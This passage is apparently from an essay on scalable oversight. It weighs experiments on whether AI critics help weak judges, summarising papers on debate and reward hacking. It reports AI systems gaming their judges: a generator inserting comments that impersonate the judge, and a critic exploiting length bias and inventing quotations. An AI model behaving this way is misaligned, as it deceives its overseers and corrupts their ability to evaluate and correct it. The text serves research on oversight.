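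Published work consists largely of ideas that succeeded, so a reviewer who approved everything would look good unless the sample included abandoned projects. The sample must also be large. With 20 projects, the measured accuracy of a reviewer who is right about 70% of them has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which could hide a modest benefit from the critic. Older models have earlier training cutoffs, which leaves more finished research to test them on, but they are also weaker, so the test is further from the case that worries skeptics. Finished research can also be wrong, as the aether theory was.

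Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 test on two unpublished papers comes close to deciding between the two sides, because the researchers who wrote them already knew the subject well and the agents couldn't look up the papers' results. But it tested the agents, not people reviewing with a critic, and both papers the agents wrote were bad.

Researchers could also give reviewers a deadline and far more proposals than they could read carefully. Unlike the other designs, this would test how well oversight works when there is too much to review. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce.

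### A critic as strong as the generator

Another design would pair a model from each generation with a critic from the same generation and count how often people accept the model's own errors, rather than planted ones. Researchers would then repeat the test with critics one or two generations older than the model, to see how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap grows.

The evidence would favor proponents if people kept accepting about the same share of wrong work from one generation to the next, and skeptics if that share rose each time even with a matched critic. If it rose, proponents would have to argue that the trend is slow enough for their purpose. A flat trend would not rule out a threshold, so the experiment should also make the arguments longer and more fragile in each generation, because Barnes and Christiano expect trouble with such arguments first.

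Engels and colleagues drew curves of this kind in 2025, though without human judges, and the five pairs of models in Elasky and colleagues' 2026 paper are a smaller step in the same direction. The published accounts of those pairs differ, which shows how little five cases can settle. The 2026 paper attributed the gains to the critic's advantage over the judge and to the judge's checking, not to the judge's own ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wrote instead that debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

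Both explanations fit the results on the programming problems. The judge that gained from debate could solve 65% of the problems alone, and the two that gained nothing could solve 59% and 52%. But the explanations lead to different predictions for human judges. If the critic's advantage matters most, better critics should help people more. If the judge has to be good enough at the task, critics may stop helping once the work is far beyond what people can do. An experiment that varied the critic and the judge separately could distinguish the two explanations.

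### Training against an assisted judge

The experimental design closest to the central dispute trains a model to win the approval of judges assisted by a critic, then scores its answers against ground truth held out of training. If approval rises, the result favors proponents when the answers improve or stay as good, and skeptics when they get worse.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, but the researchers assigned the debaters their answers and hid the source text from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing what the two sides dispute in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. One copy of a Gemini model, the generator, wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems,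 and another copy, the critic, argued that each solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, read the exchange and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

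When the generator trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and mostly stayed there.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
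| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, and they are probably right. A method that doesn't collapse is very useful to a developer without correct answers, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

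The result is good evidence that a critic can protect a weak judge during training, which nobody had shown so clearly before. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth, because he expects evaluation to go well in mathematics. Some of the details also match the skeptics' predictions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer until it won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think critics will probably learn to hack the judge by default without some such restriction.

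The limit may be harmless for a mathematics problem, where a critic can point out a wrong step in one sentence. A critic of a long research argument might need far more room to explain a subtle flaw. Even with the limit, when the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

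Another test in the paper is less encouraging for critique-based oversight, because the critic improved only slowly even though it had every reason to tell the truth. The researchers trained it with the correct answers and rewarded it for persuading a weak judge of the right verdict. The same model learned more easily when they trained it to classify solutions instead, and it did so accurately. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

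Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree with part of the skeptics' case. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in its judgment unless developers add a safeguard, and they propose debate as that safeguard. In experiments, training with a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than training without a critic.

The remaining step is to replace the AI judge with human judges assisted by critics, on less clear-cut tasks. The contract arguments above would suit this, because lawyers could supply the correct answers, which the judges would not see. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a cheaper substitute for these answers, the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge that plays no part in training. That would catch exploits that fool only the weaker judge. But the stronger judge may miss the same errors, so a skeptic would want specialists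 to grade at least a random sample of the answers on which the two judges agree.
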